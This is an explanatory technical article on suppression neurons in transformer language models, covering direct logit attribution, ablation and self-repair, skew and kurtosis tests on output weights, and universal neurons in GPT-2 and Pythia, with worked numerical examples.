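# Suppression neurons in language models and their role in erasure

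## How a single neuron changes the next-token probabilities

A suppression neuron lowers the probability of a group of related tokens, such as years or tokens containing an opening bracket. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found many of them in small GPT-2-style models. Erasure occurs when a later part of a model partly cancels what an earlier part contributed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, proposed a possible link between the two. When they disabled one part of a model, later parts compensated by very different amounts on different texts, and they suggested that different suppression neurons might be involved in each case. To judge that suggestion, we need to calculate how much one neuron can change a model's output.

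### The residual stream

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the pieces a program splits the text into before the model processes it, such as whole words, word fragments, numbers and punctuation marks. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it outputs 50,257 probabilities, which add up to one, at each position in the text.

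Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each input token. In GPT2-medium, which has 24 layers, this vector has 1,024 entries. Each layer then computes more vectors of the same length and adds them to the embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called the running total the residual stream, and the name is still used. The stream does no processing itself. It is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

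If $\mathbf{c}_i$ stands for the output of component $i$, the final residual stream at a given position is

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{c}_1 + \mathbf{c}_2 + \dots + \mathbf{c}_n$$

Rushing and Nanda count anything that adds its output to this sum as a component, whether it is a whole layer, a small part of one, or the embedding. This leaves some freedom in how finely to divide the sum.

Each transformer layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), also known as the feed-forward layer. Attention heads move information between positions. A head at the current position assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of information from their streams, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the current stream. GPT2-medium has 16 heads in every layer, which operate in parallel, each adding its own vector. The MLP works on one position at a time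 and consists of neurons, 4,096 per layer in GPT2-medium and 98,304 in the whole model.

### What one neuron computes

A neuron has two vectors of learned weights, each as long as the residual stream, and a learned constant. Call the vectors its input weights and its output weights. The neuron multiplies its input weights entry by entry with the stream (after a normalisation step), sums the products, adds the constant and passes the result through a fixed curve $\sigma$. That gives one number, the activation:

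$$a = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_{\text{in}})$$

The neuron then adds $a\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. The MLP layer's output is the sum of these vectors over all its neurons, plus a constant vector in some models.

In the GPT-2 models the curve is the GeLU, which multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. Large positive inputs come out almost unchanged and very negative ones come out close to zero. In between, the curve dips slightly below zero, to about −0.17 at its lowest, so an activation can be large and positive but never large and negative. The text determines how far a neuron pushes the stream, but training fixes the line along which it pushes. A negative input pushes backwards along that line, by at most about 0.17 times the output weights. One can therefore study what an active neuron does without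 running the model on any text.

### From the stream to probabilities

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the stream's 1,024 entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. Every step except the division is the same linear operation for every text, and Elhage and colleagues showed how to fold those steps into the neighbouring weights. This leaves only division by a single number $S$, the normalisation scale, which is proportional to the size of the final residual stream. Some newer models, including Llama 2, use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries, but the two behave alike for present purposes.

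The normalised stream then meets the unembedding, a matrix with one vector $\mathbf{u}_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The product of that vector with the normalised stream is the token's logit $\ell_t$, a score that can take any value, and the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities:

$$\ell_t = \frac{\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{r}}{S} + b_t \qquad\qquad p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s}}$$

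The sum in the second formula runs over the entire vocabulary, so each token's probability depends on every other token's logit, but only the differences between logits matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives the identity that the difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is therefore $e$ times as probable, or about 2.7 times, regardless of the other 50,255 tokens' logits.

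### The effect of one neuron on every token

Since the final stream is a sum, the logit is a sum as well. Each component contributes its own $\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{c}_i / S$, and for a neuron that contribution is

$$a \times \frac{\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}}{S}$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the same expression without the division and calls the general method direct logit attribution. We call the fraction the neuron's token effect on $t$. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by the output weights and dividing by $S$ gives the token effects for all 50,257 tokens at once. Because $S$ is positive and the same for every token, dividing by it doesn't change which tokens the neuron raises or lowers, or the order of the effects. Gurnee and colleagues leave out this division when they look for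 suppression neurons.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens, two of which are years, and that after some text ending in "in" the four logits are 3, 2, 1 and 0. A neuron fires with activation 2. Its token effects, already divided by the scale, are −0.5 on each year and zero on the other two tokens.

| Token | Logit before | Activation × token effect | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
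|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3 | 2 × −0.5 = −1 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 1984 | 2 | 2 × −0.5 = −1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The neuron added nothing to the logits of "the" and "a", yet both became more than twice as probable. Probabilities must add up to one, so the other tokens gain the probability that the years lose. They gain it in proportion to the probability they already had, so "the" stays $e$ times as probable as "a". The two years also keep their ratio to each other, and 1970 is still the most probable token, though its probability is lower than before.

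The size of the shift depends on how probable the suppressed group was to begin with. If the group held probability $p$ and the neuron lowers all its logits by $\delta$, every token outside the group has its probability multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1 - p + p\,e^{-\delta}}$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.88 and $\delta$ is 1, which gives a factor of about 2.3. If the years had a combined probability of only 0.01, the factor would be 1.006. In that case, a neuron that suppresses years can cut the probability of a year by more than half while barely changing the rest of the distribution. It has a large effect on other tokens only when years have a substantial combined probability.

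### Two conditions on this arithmetic

The formula for the token effect treats $S$ as a constant, but $S$ measures the size of the final stream, which includes the neuron's output. A neuron that adds a long vector can therefore change $S$, and every logit is divided by $S$. If $S$ in the example rose by a tenth, logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would become about 2.73, 1.82, 0.91 and 0. The order would stay the same, but the top token's probability would fall from 0.64 to 0.61 and the bottom token's would rise from 0.03 to 0.04.

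Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium that seems to act almost entirely by this route. Its weights were the fifteenth largest in the model by their measure, but its effects on the logits varied less from token to token than those of any other neuron. They increased its activation and compared the results with those for 20 randomly chosen neurons from the last two layers. As the activation increased, the scale rose sharply and the distribution flattened, while the rank of the true next token mostly stayed the same. In some cases, raising the activation made the distribution sharper instead, so they concluded that the true mechanism may be more complicated. Whatever the mechanism, a neuron whose effects on the logits vary little across tokens may still be important.

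The usual remedy is to hold the scale $S$ at the value it had when the model processed the text normally. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues did this for a model with 7 billion parameters in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), noting that the logits are linear in the layers' outputs only when the scale is fixed. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) still follows this convention. Fixing the scale makes the contributions add up properly, but it ignores any effect a component has by changing the scale.

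The other condition concerns what comes after the neuron. Only the normalisation and the unembedding follow the last MLP layer, and Elhage and colleagues remark that the map from activations to logits there is a simple linear function. The output of a neuron in layer 10 of 24, however, enters the residual stream that all the later heads and neurons take as input, and their outputs change in response. They may build on the neuron's output, move it to another position in the text, or cancel part of it, which is the erasure mentioned above. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes the problem this causes for direct logit attribution in a four-layer model. The method reads a component's output through the unembedding, which assumes that what the component added is still there at the end. The attribution is misleading where a later layer has removed it.

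Interference from later layers is a minor concern for neurons near the end of a model, since few layers remain, but an early neuron's token effects may have little to do with its function.

### Direct effects and ablations

A component's direct effect on a token is the amount its own output adds to that token's logit, with the scale held fixed and all influence on later components left out. In the example, the neuron's direct effect on 1970 is −1. The direct effect is specific to a text and a token. Rushing and Nanda generally measure it on the token that comes next in the text, while McGrath and colleagues use the token to which the model gives the highest probability. A component has a direct effect only at its own position, and it can influence predictions at other positions only through a later attention head.

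To capture the indirect influence as well, researchers need an intervention called ablation. They run the model with the component's output replaced, let the change carry through the later components, and measure how the logit changes. Researchers use several kinds of replacement.

- Zero ablation puts a vector of zeros in place of the output.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over many texts.
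- Resample ablation puts in the output that the component produced on some other text.

The choice of ablation method can matter a lot. Heads and layers seldom have an average output of zero, so zeroing one removes a constant contribution that later components received throughout training, and may leave the stream with an unusual size. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zero ablation can push a model away from its naturally occurring internal states, which undermines conclusions about what the component normally does. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and discards whatever was specific to the text. Resample ablation uses an output the component has actually produced, but a single random draw may happen to favour the token under study. McGrath and colleagues therefore used replacements from 15 other prompts. Their results still varied a lot between replacements, although on average the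 ablated layer's direct effect went to about zero.

None of these ablations removes a neuron without side effects. Rushing and Nanda point out that an ablated model may be in an internal state that no input text could produce and that its training did not prepare it for.

### Centred logits

An ablation can lower a token's logit without making the token less probable. If every logit shifts by the same amount, the shift cancels in the softmax and the probabilities stay the same. To account for this, both McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda centre the logits by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary from each one.

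In the four-token example, the average logit is 1.5 before the neuron acts and 1 after. The centred logits go from 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 to 1, 0, 0 and −1. The two years each lose 0.5, and the other two tokens each gain 0.5 even though the neuron doesn't change their raw logits. This side effect is tiny with a real vocabulary. A neuron that lowers the logits of 300 tokens by 1 lowers the average over 50,257 tokens by only 0.006. Centring matters mainly for components that raise or lower almost all logits at once.

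### Self-repair

If nothing later in the model depended on a component, and the scale did not move, ablating it would change the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect. The two numbers usually differ, and the difference is what researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda define it, with centred logits, as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the direct effect of the ablated component.

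In their example, an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct next token. They replace its output with one from an unrelated text, which usually contributes almost nothing to this token, so the direct effect falls to roughly zero and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is about −0.5. The logit, however, falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the rest of the model has compensated for three fifths of the loss.

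The meaning of the sign depends on whether the component raises or lowers the token's logit. If the logit had fallen by 0.7 in the same case, the formula would give −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this "downstream breakage" rather than repair, because later components did worse without the head's output. For a component that lowers the logit, a negative result means compensation instead. If its direct effect is −0.5 and ablating it raises the logit by only 0.2, the formula gives 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, because the later components have kept most of the suppression in place.

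The residual stream is additive, and ablating the head doesn't change the outputs of earlier components, so the 0.3 must consist of changes in the direct effects of later heads and MLP layers, together with any change in the normalisation scale. None of these later components needs to have favoured the token. For example, one that lowers the token's logit by 0.4 in the normal run, but by only 0.1 once the head is ablated, supplies the full 0.3. Because an MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, a single neuron's share of the self-repair is its direct effect in the ablated run minus its direct effect in the normal run.

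## Finding suppression neurons from their output weights

A neuron's token effects follow from its weights, so a researcher can calculate them for every neuron in a model and look for patterns. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues used such calculations to argue that MLP layers mostly work by raising the logits of likely tokens. Gurnee and colleagues later found many neurons that lower logits instead, and revised that account for the late layers.

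### The promotion account

Geva and colleagues took ten random neurons from every layer of two models, the 12-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they ranked the vocabulary by token effect, and graduate students looked for themes among the top 30 tokens. One GPT-2 neuron had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi" near the top of its ranking. The students matched 37% of the top tokens to a theme in GPT-2 and 55% in the other model, compared with 16% and 23% for random vectors. Because they looked only at the top of each ranking, they could easily have missed the theme of a suppression neuron, whose coherent group of tokens is at the bottom.

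In a separate experiment, Geva and colleagues tested whether likely tokens reach the top because neurons raise them or because neurons lower their rivals. They ran 2,000 passages through a 24-layer GPT-2. In each layer, they took the ten neurons that added the longest vectors to the residual stream and recorded how much each one changed the logit of a chosen token. The chosen token was either the model's eventual answer, at the layer where it moved into first place permanently, or a token that lost first place.

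Tokens that moved into first place received an average score of 1.3 from the ten neurons, with scores ranging from −4.9 to 8.5. Tokens that fell received an average of 0.1, with a range of −3.6 to 4.0. Since the average for the falling tokens was close to zero, Geva and colleagues concluded that these tokens lose their place because other tokens overtake them, not because neurons push them down.

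This evidence is weaker for the last layers than for the rest of the model. The average would also be near zero if some neurons raised a token strongly and others lowered it strongly. The analysis of events in which a token moved into first place also excluded the last layer. When Geva and colleagues broke the scores down by layer, the pattern changed in the last two of the 24 layers, where some neurons sharply lowered the logit of the leading token. They traced the most extreme scores, positive and negative, to about 1.7% of the neurons, which raise either very unlikely tokens or very common ones.

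Gurnee and colleagues say their result refines this account. They claim that late MLP layers build predictions by suppressing concepts as well as promoting them.

### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues studied five GPT2-medium models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. The seed is the number that determines a model's weights before training. In all five models, they found neurons whose output weights follow one of three patterns.

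| Kind | Effect on the logits | How it shows up in the statistics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction neuron | Raises a coherent group, leaves most other tokens nearly unchanged | High kurtosis, positive skew | Raises whole numbers from 1700 to 2050 |
| Suppression neuron | Lowers a coherent group, leaves most other tokens nearly unchanged | High kurtosis, negative skew | Lowers tokens that contain an opening bracket |
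| Partition neuron | Raises one large part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest | High variance | Raises tokens that begin with a space, lowers those that don't |

Gurnee and colleagues found one neuron that raises the logits of numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years when they occur in text, and another that lowers them. They also found neurons for other groups of tokens, including second-person pronouns and single-digit numbers. In some cases, a cluster of neurons all affected the same tokens, so a model may have several suppression neurons for one group.

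The partition example depends on how GPT-2 splits text into tokens. The tokenizer usually attaches a space to the word after it, so a common word has one token with a leading space and another without. A token with a leading space normally starts a new word, while one without may continue the current word. A neuron that raises the logits of all tokens with a leading space and lowers those of all tokens without one therefore shifts the prediction towards a new word. This neuron isn't a suppression neuron, even though it lowers the logits of thousands of tokens, because it changes nearly the whole vocabulary rather than one small group.

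### How the test works

Gurnee and colleagues could not inspect 98,304 neurons per model by eye, so they used summary statistics to detect the three patterns in three steps.

1. For each token $t$, calculate the cosine of the angle between the neuron's output weights and the token's unembedding vector. With GPT-2's vocabulary this gives 50,257 numbers between −1 and 1:

$$z_t = \frac{\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}_t\rVert \, \lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}\rVert}$$

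2. Calculate the variance, skew and kurtosis of these numbers. If $N$ is the number of tokens and $\mu$ the average cosine, then

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t (z_t - \mu)^2 \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \left(\frac{z_t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^3 \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \left(\frac{z_t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

3. Look for high kurtosis with negative skew (suppression), high kurtosis with positive skew (prediction), or high variance (partition).

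The cosine has the same sign as the token effect, but it leaves out the lengths of the two vectors. Dividing by the length of the output weights makes the variance comparable between neurons with large and small weights. Dividing by the length of the unembedding vector prevents a token from standing out only because its vector is long. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) use the dot products without this division for a related purpose, and they mask certain poorly trained tokens whose extreme vector lengths would otherwise distort the results.

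Before calculating anything, Gurnee and colleagues also fold the learned part of LayerNorm into the neighbouring weights, as described above, and subtract averages from the output weights and the unembedding. These changes remove parts of the weights that cannot affect the probabilities and make the average cosine roughly zero.

The variance measures the overall spread of the cosines. In 1,024 dimensions, a vector in a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/1,024, or about 0.001, with any fixed vector. That gives a rough baseline for GPT2-medium, and a partition neuron should lie well above it. The neuron described earlier that seems to act through the normalisation scale is at the low extreme.

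Skew and kurtosis depend on the shape of the distribution rather than its width. Cubing keeps the sign of a deviation, so the skew is negative when the tokens furthest from the average lie below it. The fourth power is always positive and grows fast, so a few distant tokens on either side of the average can dominate the kurtosis. A Gaussian distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Some researchers subtract the 3 and report excess kurtosis instead.

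### A worked example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, and a neuron has an effect of −1 on ten of them and 0 on the rest. The average is −0.01. The ten tokens lie 0.99 below it and the other 990 lie 0.01 above it, so

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{10 \times 0.99^2 + 990 \times 0.01^2}{1000} = 0.0099$$

The same calculation with third and fourth powers gives a skew of about −9.8 and a kurtosis of about 98. The table compares this neuron with some others. The two noisy versions add Gaussian noise to all 1,000 effects.

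| Effects on 1,000 tokens | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 on 10 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.0099 | −9.8 | 98 |
| +1 on 10 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.0099 | 9.8 | 98 |
| +0.5 on half, −0.5 on half | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 on 10 tokens, −1 on another 10, 0 on the rest | 0.02 | 0 | 50 |
| −1 on 10 tokens, 0 on the rest, plus noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.020 | −3.5 | 27 |
| −1 on 10 tokens, 0 on the rest, plus noise with standard deviation 0.2 | 0.050 | −0.9 | 6.7 |

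The neuron that splits the vocabulary in half has the lowest possible kurtosis, because every token lies equally far from the average. Its variance is 25 times that of the first neuron.

A test based on the sign of the skew cannot classify a neuron that raises ten tokens and lowers another ten. The neuron's kurtosis is high, but the two groups' contributions to the skew cancel. If the lowered group were slightly larger, or its effects slightly stronger, the skew would be negative and the test would classify the neuron as a suppression neuron, even though it also raises a group of tokens.

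The noisy versions are closer to a real neuron, whose cosines with unrelated tokens are small but rarely exactly zero. Noise a fifth as strong as the suppression lowers the kurtosis from 98 to below 7.

### Where to draw the line

Two plots by Gurnee and colleagues separate neurons with a kurtosis above 10 from the rest. One shows the distribution of skews among the high-kurtosis neurons in the last four layers. This threshold is convenient for the plots, but the definition of a suppression neuron does not depend on it.

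The idealised example helps to explain why no single threshold would suit every model. If a neuron has the same effect on a fraction $p$ of the vocabulary and none on the rest, then

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 3$$

The kurtosis depends only on the fraction of the vocabulary in the group, because the size of the effect cancels out. A kurtosis above 10 then means that the group makes up less than about 8.4% of the vocabulary, or roughly 4,200 tokens in GPT-2. A group of 350 tokens gives a kurtosis of about 142 in GPT-2, but would give about 285 in a vocabulary twice as large, even if the neuron had the same effect on those tokens.

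Counts of suppression neurons are therefore hard to compare between models with different vocabularies, even if the threshold is the same.

### Testing what a group has in common

By definition, a suppression neuron suppresses a coherent group of tokens, but neither skew nor kurtosis measures coherence. In the worked example, the kurtosis would be 98 whether the ten tokens were all years or were unrelated.

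To find out what the affected tokens share, Gurnee and colleagues used several hundred automated tests. They had written these tests to explain when neurons fire, and then applied them to the effects on the vocabulary. Each test has a yes-or-no label, such as whether a token contains a digit or consists entirely of capitals. It measures how much of the variance the label explains:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2_{\text{no}} + \beta\,\sigma^2_{\text{yes}}}{\sigma^2}$$

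Here $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens with the label, $\sigma^2_{\text{yes}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{no}}$ are the variances among tokens with and without it, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance over all tokens. If the ten suppressed tokens in the example are years and the label is "year", the effects do not vary within either group and the result is 1. If the label also covers ten unaffected tokens, the result falls to about 0.49. A label unrelated to the neuron gives a result near 0. The result is the same whether the neuron raises or lowers the labelled tokens, so one still needs the direction of the effect to tell a prediction neuron from a suppression neuron.

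Such tests can detect only groups that someone has written a label for. Grammatical and typographical groups are easier to describe than a group of loosely related topics. Gurnee and colleagues note that relying on manual analysis and ready-made labels limits the scope of their interpretations.

Some evidence from larger models suggests that high kurtosis and coherence tend to occur together. Avrahamy and colleagues compared random neurons with neurons that Hong and colleagues had identified as strongly promoting a single concept. The median concept-promoting neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and higher than 95% in OLMo-7B. This supports using kurtosis as a first filter, but it is less direct evidence about suppression neurons because the identified neurons promote concepts.

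Published examples tend to be unusually clear. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, present six case studies of prediction and suppression neurons, one for each of six relationships between a neuron's input and output weights. For five of the six, they picked the neuron with the highest kurtosis in its category, and they acknowledge that this could be called cherry-picking. A neuron that barely passes a threshold may be much harder to interpret.

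### Which neurons recur across models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for universal neurons, which fire on the same inputs in separately trained models. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the five GPT2-medium models and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. They then calculated the correlation between each neuron in one model and every neuron in each of the other four.

With nearly 100,000 candidates in each model, even an unremarkable neuron will have some partner with which it correlates fairly well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore computed a baseline. They multiplied the activations in each layer of the other models by a random matrix, which replaces the individual neurons with random mixtures of them, and again looked for the best match. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the difference between the two, averaged over the four models:

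$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron in model $m$ and $\bar{\rho}$ the correlation with a random mixture. They call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they concede that there is no principled threshold.

By this measure, very few neurons are universal. Gurnee and colleagues give the share in GPT2-medium as 1.23%, although their count of 1,253 out of 98,304 comes to 1.27%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a small model from a different family, and 4.16% in GPT2-small. They suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but say this remains an open question without experiments on larger models.

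Almost all of the universal neurons in the later layers of GPT2-medium are prediction, suppression or partition neurons. The correlations used to find universal neurons depend on when neurons fire, while the skew and kurtosis used to classify them depend only on weights, yet both methods pick out the same small population of late neurons. Suppression neurons are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

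A suppression neuron need not be universal. The skew and kurtosis statistics cover every neuron in the five models, including the 98% or more that have no close match in the other models. A high correlation between two matched neurons also doesn't establish that they suppress the same tokens, because it is calculated only from their activations.

### Universal neurons during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, examined when universal neurons appear. They computed correlations over 5 million tokens for five GPT-2 Small models at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training.

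| Training completed | Neurons with excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| Half | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| Three quarters | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the universal neurons were therefore already present after a quarter of training. The percentages at 0.5 are somewhat higher than Gurnee and colleagues' 4.16% for a model of the same size. This might be because Nandan and colleagues used much less text, or because they counted matches separately for each pair of models instead of averaging over four.

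More than 80% of neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. This share was consistently above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the early-middle layers.

They also set the outputs of all universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially. Zeroing all the other neurons reportedly had very little effect, which is surprising because they make up about 94% of the model's MLP neurons. Zero ablation has known problems, so the comparison is weak evidence about what universal neurons normally contribute.

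Nandan and colleagues don't sort their neurons into prediction and suppression neurons, so their results bear on suppression only indirectly. If almost all universal neurons in the late layers of GPT-2 Small are of the same kinds as those in GPT2-medium, then many suppression neurons probably form early and keep their role. Avrahamy and colleagues offer more direct evidence about the output weights, though they don't separate prediction from suppression neurons either. They found that kurtosis rises sharply early in the training of OLMo-2 7B, which means the model learns high kurtosis rather than getting it from its architecture or random starting weights.

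### What the test misses

The skew and kurtosis test works best for neurons that have a single effect on one small group of tokens. A neuron that lowers the logits of a fifth of the vocabulary by the same amount has a kurtosis of only 3.25, close to a Gaussian's 3, although it may reduce the probability of far more tokens than a typical suppression neuron does. The neuron in the last row of the worked example would also fail a kurtosis threshold of 10, even though it suppresses its ten tokens as strongly as the neuron in the first row does. Many neurons could also produce the same total suppression by each contributing a little, and none of them would stand out.

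Neurons with several roles raise a similar problem. Avrahamy and colleagues suggest that a low-kurtosis neuron may combine several high-kurtosis directions, each with its own group of tokens. Their method searches for a vector that stays close to the neuron's output weights but has higher kurtosis. It then masks the tokens responsible and searches again, 50 times for each set of weights.

Since the search is designed to raise kurtosis, finding high-kurtosis vectors proves little by itself. Removing one of them is a better test. Avrahamy and colleagues prompted two models to turn a neuron's output weights into words. Removing one of the vectors from the weights made that vector's tokens 87% to 90% less frequent in the resulting text, while removing a different vector made them slightly more frequent on average. A single neuron can therefore carry several fairly separate token groups. If one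 of those groups is suppressed, the neuron's overall skew and kurtosis may not reveal it.

The test also cannot show when a neuron fires. Output weights determine which tokens a neuron would suppress when active, but a neuron that rarely activates will seldom suppress anything. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), for example, studies models that pass the residual stream through the same block of layers several times. A neuron in the block has the same output weights on every pass, so its classification cannot change, even though its activation can. In gated neurons, which most newer models use, the activation can also be strongly negative, and a neuron with negative skew then raises the logits of its group.

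Most of the evidence also comes from small models. Gurnee and colleagues measured universality only in models with a few hundred million parameters, and only across random seeds within one family at a time. They applied the skew and kurtosis test to five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards, and the results were largely the same as in GPT2-medium.

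## Where suppression neurons sit and when they fire

Suppression neurons are most common in the last few layers of a model. Gurnee and colleagues compared the kurtosis and skew of neurons across the layers of their five GPT2-medium models. Prediction neurons become steadily more common from about the halfway point, until the balance shifts abruptly towards suppression neurons at the very end. This pattern varies little between the five seeds.

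GPT-2's tied embeddings could have produced this pattern artificially. The model uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to calculate the output logits, so if the current token is "1970", its embedding also counts towards "1970" as the next token. A late neuron that only removed leftover information about the current token could then look like a suppression neuron. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also tested the five Pythia models, which use separate matrices. These models range from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and show much the same pattern, so tied embeddings are unlikely to be the main cause.

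### Counts in three families of models

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) counts prediction and suppression neurons in 11 models: four GPT-2, four Pythia and three Microsoft Phi models. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint, peak about 85% of the way through the layers and then decline. Suppression neurons are densest in the final layers of all 11 models.

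In the Phi models, prediction neurons make up nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons 25%. These densities are five to eight times those in GPT-2 and three to seven times those in Pythia. If the same ratios hold for suppression neurons alone, a late layer of GPT2-medium would have roughly 130 to 200 of them. Phi models also outperform other models of similar size, but a comparison of three families cannot show whether the extra neurons are related to that performance.

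Lad and colleagues also tracked how the prediction develops with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, as if that layer were the last. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far each intermediate prediction was from the final one. The intermediate predictions got little closer to the final one in the first half of the network. The divergence then fell as prediction neurons became common. It kept falling after about 90% of the layers, where prediction neurons were already becoming less common, and in some Pythia models it fell even faster there.

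From these and other measurements, they proposed that models process text in four overlapping stages:

1. Detokenization combines neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering builds up information about the context.
3. Prediction ensembling turns this information into candidate next tokens, with the help of prediction neurons.
4. Residual sharpening finishes the distribution, with suppression neurons in the majority.

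The published version, by Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, describes the last stage as the suppression of irrelevant features.

### Models that reuse their layers

In an ordinary transformer, the late layers are also the ones closest to the prediction. Looped models, which run the same layers several times, help to separate these two properties. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* measured the fraction of prediction and suppression neurons in each layer of several such models. Ouro 1.4B runs all 24 of its layers four times, so both kinds of neuron can act on every pass. In the other models, most prediction and suppression neurons are in the coda, a few separate layers that run once after the last pass.

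This suggests that suppression neurons form where a model has to produce a prediction. Ouro's training loss adds up the losses from every pass, so each pass has to end in a usable prediction. When the researchers applied the logit lens to multiple-choice science questions, accuracy in Ouro's later passes first fell and then recovered. They interpret this as the early layers partly converting the stream back out of next-token form. However, the looped models also differ in size, training and normalisation, so the presence of a coda may not be the only reason the neurons' locations differ.

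### When suppression neurons fire

Many suppression neurons are probably inactive most of the time. They are one of the main kinds of late universal neuron, and Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have a large negative constant $b_{\text{in}}$. The input to the activation function is therefore usually negative and the activation close to zero, though occasionally the input is strongly positive.

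They also noticed that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the group being suppressed. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years is much more likely to be active just before "1970" than before a token that isn't a year, and it then makes the correct token less probable. They report this for the neurons they examined and give no overall rate.

Their explanation is that the neurons fire when the next token plausibly, but not certainly, belongs to the group. Suppose a year is plausible at 20 of a text's 1,000 positions, and one follows at 8 of those 20 and nowhere else. A neuron that fires at exactly those 20 positions fires before all 8 years, but before only 12 of the other 992 tokens, or 1.2%. It is over 80 times as likely to fire before a year as before another token, but most of the time it fires, no year follows.

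Whether the neuron improves the predictions depends on the probability the rest of the model gives to years. Suppose this probability is 0.6 at each of the 20 positions, but a year follows at only 8 of them. If the neuron lowers the logits of all years by 0.81, their combined probability falls to 0.4. The log probability of the correct token drops by 0.41 at those 8 positions and rises by 0.41 at the other 12, an average gain of 0.08. If the rest of the model had already given years a probability of 0.4, suppressing them would have made the predictions worse on average.

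The explanation therefore assumes that the model would overestimate the group's probability without its suppression neurons. Gurnee and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition and did not test it by disabling the neurons. Another possible explanation is that a neuron responds to how strongly earlier components have raised the logits of years, and cancels some of the increase regardless of uncertainty. Such a neuron would also fire more often before years. When a year is almost certain to come next, a neuron that responds to uncertainty should be less active, while one that responds to the strength of the prediction should be at its most active.

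### The ensemble hypothesis

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the prediction and suppression neurons for one group of tokens form an ensemble. Each neuron roughly estimates whether the next token belongs to the group, and because their errors are partly independent, the combined estimate is more reliable. It should also be better calibrated, meaning that the probabilities more closely match how often the tokens occur.

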